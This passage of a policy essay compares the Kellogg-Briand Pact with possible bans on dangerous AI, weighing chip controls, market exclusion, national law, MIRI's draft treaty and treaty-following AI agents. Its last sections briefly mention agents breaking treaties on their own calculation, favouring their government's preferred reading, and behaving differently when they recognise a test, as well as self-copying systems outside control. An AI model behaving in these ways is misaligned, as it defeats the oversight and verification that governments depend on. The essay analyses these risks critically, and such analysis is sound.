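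Even governments that were sure a state had broken an AI treaty would have few ways to respond under it. The Kellogg-Briand Pact released other states from their promise not to fight a violator. A similar provision in an AI treaty would release them from their promise not to build self-replicating AI, which would spread the technology the treaty was meant to prevent. They would also have no claim to conquered territory to reject. They could still restrict trade or stop selling chips, but the violator may already have all the chips it needs.

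Suppose a defector finally proves the breach and A shuts the programme down. Technicians can delete every copy they find but may be unable to prove they found them all. If the system can still copy itself, one missed copy could undo their work.

The treaty would still make some difference. A would have to explain itself, governments would have a shared reason to ask questions, and an engineer inside the institute would know that the work was illegal. When Japan invaded Manchuria, Stimson and the League got about as much help from the pact, and they had the advantage of knowing where the Japanese army was.

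### "The pact failed, so AI bans are worthless"

A promise alone is unlikely to stop a powerful state that badly wants something. But the lack of penalties doesn't fully explain why the Kellogg-Briand Pact failed. The League Covenant had sanctions, and Italy still conquered Ethiopia. If the Pact's failure showed that AI bans without penalties are worthless, the conquest of Ethiopia would show that bans with penalties are worthless too.

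The comparison also assumes that every forbidden act is equally tempting. Japan expected to benefit from taking Manchuria. Few governments would want an AI system that copied itself beyond their control, because they would be among its victims. A ban on such systems could partly work like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, since each party has its own reason to comply. The pact's failure in the 1930s doesn't show whether a ban with this advantage would work. The advantage disappears, however, if a government believes that it can control the system or that a rival will build one first.

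An unenforced ban is worthless only if it is no better than having no ban. The pact did not stop Japan from seizing Manchuria, but it later helped lawyers justify aid to Britain and the prosecution of aggressors. An AI ban could have similar legal uses even if it did not prevent the first breach.

### "The pact worked in the end, so AI bans will"

The premise is already doubtful, and even Hathaway and Shapiro accept that the pact needed a world war before it could work. A ban aimed at the most serious AI risks would have to prevent a comparable disaster, so a ban that began to work only after one would have failed.

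The inference also assumes that non-recognition would work against AI as it may have worked against conquest. It is least likely to work against systems that a government uses in secret.

States that obey an AI ban may also find it harder to wait for the rule to take hold. In the 1930s a country could refrain from conquest without falling so far behind a rival that it lost its own territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government that feared this could abandon the ban long before it took hold, even if it would prefer that everyone comply.

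## What would an unenforced AI ban need in order to matter later?

Any government could refuse to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, as Stimson did, without needing an army, an agency or anyone's permission. It could also keep refusing for decades, as the United States did over the Baltic states. A state that builds a forbidden AI system does not need other governments to recognise what it has built, so an AI ban would need a substitute for non-recognition. The main candidates are limits on access to markets and on the supply of chips and computing power, public attribution of breaches, and national law.

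### Refusing market access

Governments with large markets could refuse to let a violator's companies sell AI products there, much as LaForge and Orr proposed for middle powers. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions a similar condition for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Market exclusion can cover everything the violator sells, including products unrelated to the forbidden system, whereas non-recognition withheld only benefits connected with the conquered land.

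In the earlier invented example, a state that built a forbidden system for its own use still gained 18 when all ten other states refused to buy access to it. Suppose that if those states discovered the breach, they would also shut out its ordinary AI products, and it would lose 40. If discovery were certain, the state would lose 22 overall. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only 12, so the project is still worth 6. Exclusion deters this project only if the chance of discovery is above 45 per cent.

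A violator could evade exclusion by selling through companies registered elsewhere, or withstand it by relying on its home market. A large economy could also threaten tariffs in return, and a country that exports little would have less to lose from exclusion.

### Withholding chips and cloud computing

Very few companies control the supply of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they use, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes a machine essential for producing those processors. A handful of governments could therefore impose a serious penalty by cutting off a violator's supply, whereas non-recognition needed dozens of governments. AI chips are also useful for only a few years, so a violator with enough of them today would eventually need more.

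A violator could still stockpile or smuggle chips, or learn to make its own, as China is doing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million NVIDIA H100 chips into China. The tool is also one-sided, because the United States has the most influence over the supply and is home to many of the companies that an AI ban would have to restrain.

A state can also rent computing power from data centres abroad (cloud computing). The data centre's owner can cut off a customer immediately, while a chip seller cannot take back a chip it has sold. But a violator could rent through front companies, so the owner would have to know who its customers really were.

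### Naming the violator

Public attribution means that a government or a trusted body names the violator and publishes its evidence. This alone may do little harm to a powerful state, but market exclusion and chip controls depend on it whenever the breach is secret. Intelligence agencies, security companies and AI developers hold most of the evidence, and they often have reasons to withhold it. For example, an intelligence agency may expose its source by publishing.

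A government accused of breaking a treaty can deny the breach, or admit it but deny having ordered it. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents will make the second excuse easier. An agent might break a treaty because it calculates that this would help its government, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the government had ordered it. Agents are also less likely than officials to leak, and they do not face prosecution. This could remove the kind of inside testimony that exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

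Scher and colleagues would protect informants by cancelling secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting violations and by offering them and their families asylum. A single country could offer asylum even if the ban were unenforced, just as it could refuse to recognise a conquest.

### Putting the ban into national law

Parliaments and courts could give an unenforced treaty penalties within their own countries. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American companies and citizens. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the country joined the Montreal Protocol. A country could likewise make it a crime to build what an AI treaty forbids, or let people harmed by a forbidden system sue its developer without having to prove negligence. Such a law would avoid the main objection at Nuremberg because it would set the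 penalty before anyone broke the rule.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think most researchers want to obey the law. They also suggest that states could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A company could move to a country without such a law, though it would have to persuade its staff to follow. A government running a secret project would be unlikely to prosecute the people working on it.

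National law is probably the closest substitute for non-recognition, since one country can adopt it alone and keep it for decades. Like non-recognition, it is weak against a great power that has decided to break the rule. Withholding chips could do more to stop such a state, but the few suppliers would have to agree in advance.

### Declare first and enforce later?

Shotwell hoped that sanctions would follow the pact, and some advocates of AI agreements might accept a declaration in the same hope. The best precedent for this sequence is the protection of the ozone layer. On 22 March 1985, a conference organised by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (UNEP, *Vienna Convention Final Act*, 1985). The governments promised to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and share information. The convention contained no legally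 binding controls or targets, according to *Vienna Convention*, a Turkish government summary.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and on some related substances. It also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because the original text in UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. UNEP's later version extends the import ban to further groups of chemicals, so the parties could update the rule without starting again. The Vienna Convention had 198 parties by March 2022, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

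This success is weaker evidence about unenforced bans than it first seems. The Vienna Convention did not ban CFCs, so no country could discredit it by openly breaking a ban, as Japan did to the pact in 1931. The conference that adopted the convention also asked UNEP to prepare a protocol on CFCs, whereas the pact was a complete ban with no plan for adding anything to it.

Circumstances helped too. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest were able to develop substitutes. There are also few leading AI developers, but they have no obvious safe substitute for their most capable systems. The expert group on autonomous weapons is probably the closest AI equivalent to the Vienna process.

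### Would a weak agreement get in the way?

An opponent of declaring a ban first and adding enforcement later could argue that a weak agreement uses up the political will for a strong one, because leaders take credit at the signing and voters turn to other issues. The League never added the pact's complete ban on war to its Covenant, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections, which gives this argument some support.

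But neither case shows that holding out for enforcement would have made governments accept it. Britain had already refused the Geneva Protocol of 1924, which provided for sanctions, and the US Senate would very probably have rejected a pact that included them. So the political will for enforcement probably wasn't there for the pact to use up.

The objection that a weak agreement comes too late is stronger for AI. Even the successful ozone negotiations took thirty months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. At the four-month doubling time mentioned earlier, AI time horizons would grow about 180-fold in that period. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes enforcement harder, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would also have to check how people use AI, which is more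 intrusive than checking how they train it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. It may be right about the danger, but governments that refuse small steps are unlikely to accept a much larger one without some new shock.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

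In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, published Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which puts enforcement first. The agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers had worked out how to do so safely, which could take decades.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations used. The table shows how long each kind of training run would take on 16 H100 chips and on 100,000. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

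| Calculations in one training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 100 seconds |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | 7 days to 2 years | 100 seconds to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours |

Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show how the chips were used. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Normally only member countries could buy chips, which would give other countries a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though according to the draft, members could stop this too.

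A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council ordered an inspection, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. In the earlier example of the research institute in state A, these rules would have stopped A from simply refusing to show its records.

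They would work less well if A were the United States or China. The council would at first consist of only those two countries, and inspections would need both to consent, so each could block inspections of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. The version published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead has a council of 15 states that could order inspections by majority vote. That removes the veto, but it would probably make the two leading AI powers less willing to join.

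The limits could go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Officials would interview researchers and track where some of them worked. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

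As a last resort, if sanctions failed or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment involved, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft forbids using such attacks to annex territory or change a regime. It describes the attacks as self-defence and cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

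This is legally doubtful, because the UN Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and building an AI system is not one. Members of an AI agreement also could not waive the Charter's protection of countries that had not joined. Each attacker would decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough, as Kellogg had allowed in 1928, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could block any finding against itself. Enforcing an AI ban this way could weaken the ban on force that the pact helped to establish.

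Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and an appendix sketches a gradual route to the agreement. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

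The paper presents this as a hypothetical path and does not recommend it. Even so, it brings the paper's position closer to the declare-first side. The path resembles the ozone negotiations more than the pact, because its early steps would produce information that inspectors could use later.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI systems. Governments would use agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for rules that its plan might breach, work out what they mean and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was above an agreed level, it would refuse or suggest another plan.

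Other states would then have less need to monitor everything a government did with its agents, and such monitoring might reveal military secrets. If the agents refused to break the ban, nobody would have to punish a breach. The idea seems best suited to bans on particular actions, such as cyberattacks on power grids, where the agent given the order would also apply the rule.

AI systems can already argue about international law reasonably well. In an experiment described in the article, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, where students argue an imaginary case before an international court. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weak. In other tests, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law, which come from what states do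 and accept as law. The models described the correct method but did not follow it, relying partly on reports by non-profit organisations. An AI agent's explanation of a decision may therefore not show how the agent reached it.

Agents may also lean towards the interpretation their government prefers, since common training methods reward answers that please the user. Each state's own software would then judge that state's case, which would repeat the pact's problem with self-defence. The article suggests that governments could test the agents until every government accepted the results. But some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and each government would still have to check that the others were using the agents it had tested, which would require some of the outside inspection the proposal is meant to reduce.

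The proposal for treaty-following agents covers only those used by states, leaving private ones for later work. A government could also give a forbidden task to a department whose agents do not follow the treaty, or build a new agent that does not. Treaty-following agents could help a government that wants to comply and prove it, but they could not stop another government from training a forbidden system. They would also have to obey the treaty reliably. If developers knew how to guarantee that, fear of losing control of AI would be a much weaker reason for a ban.
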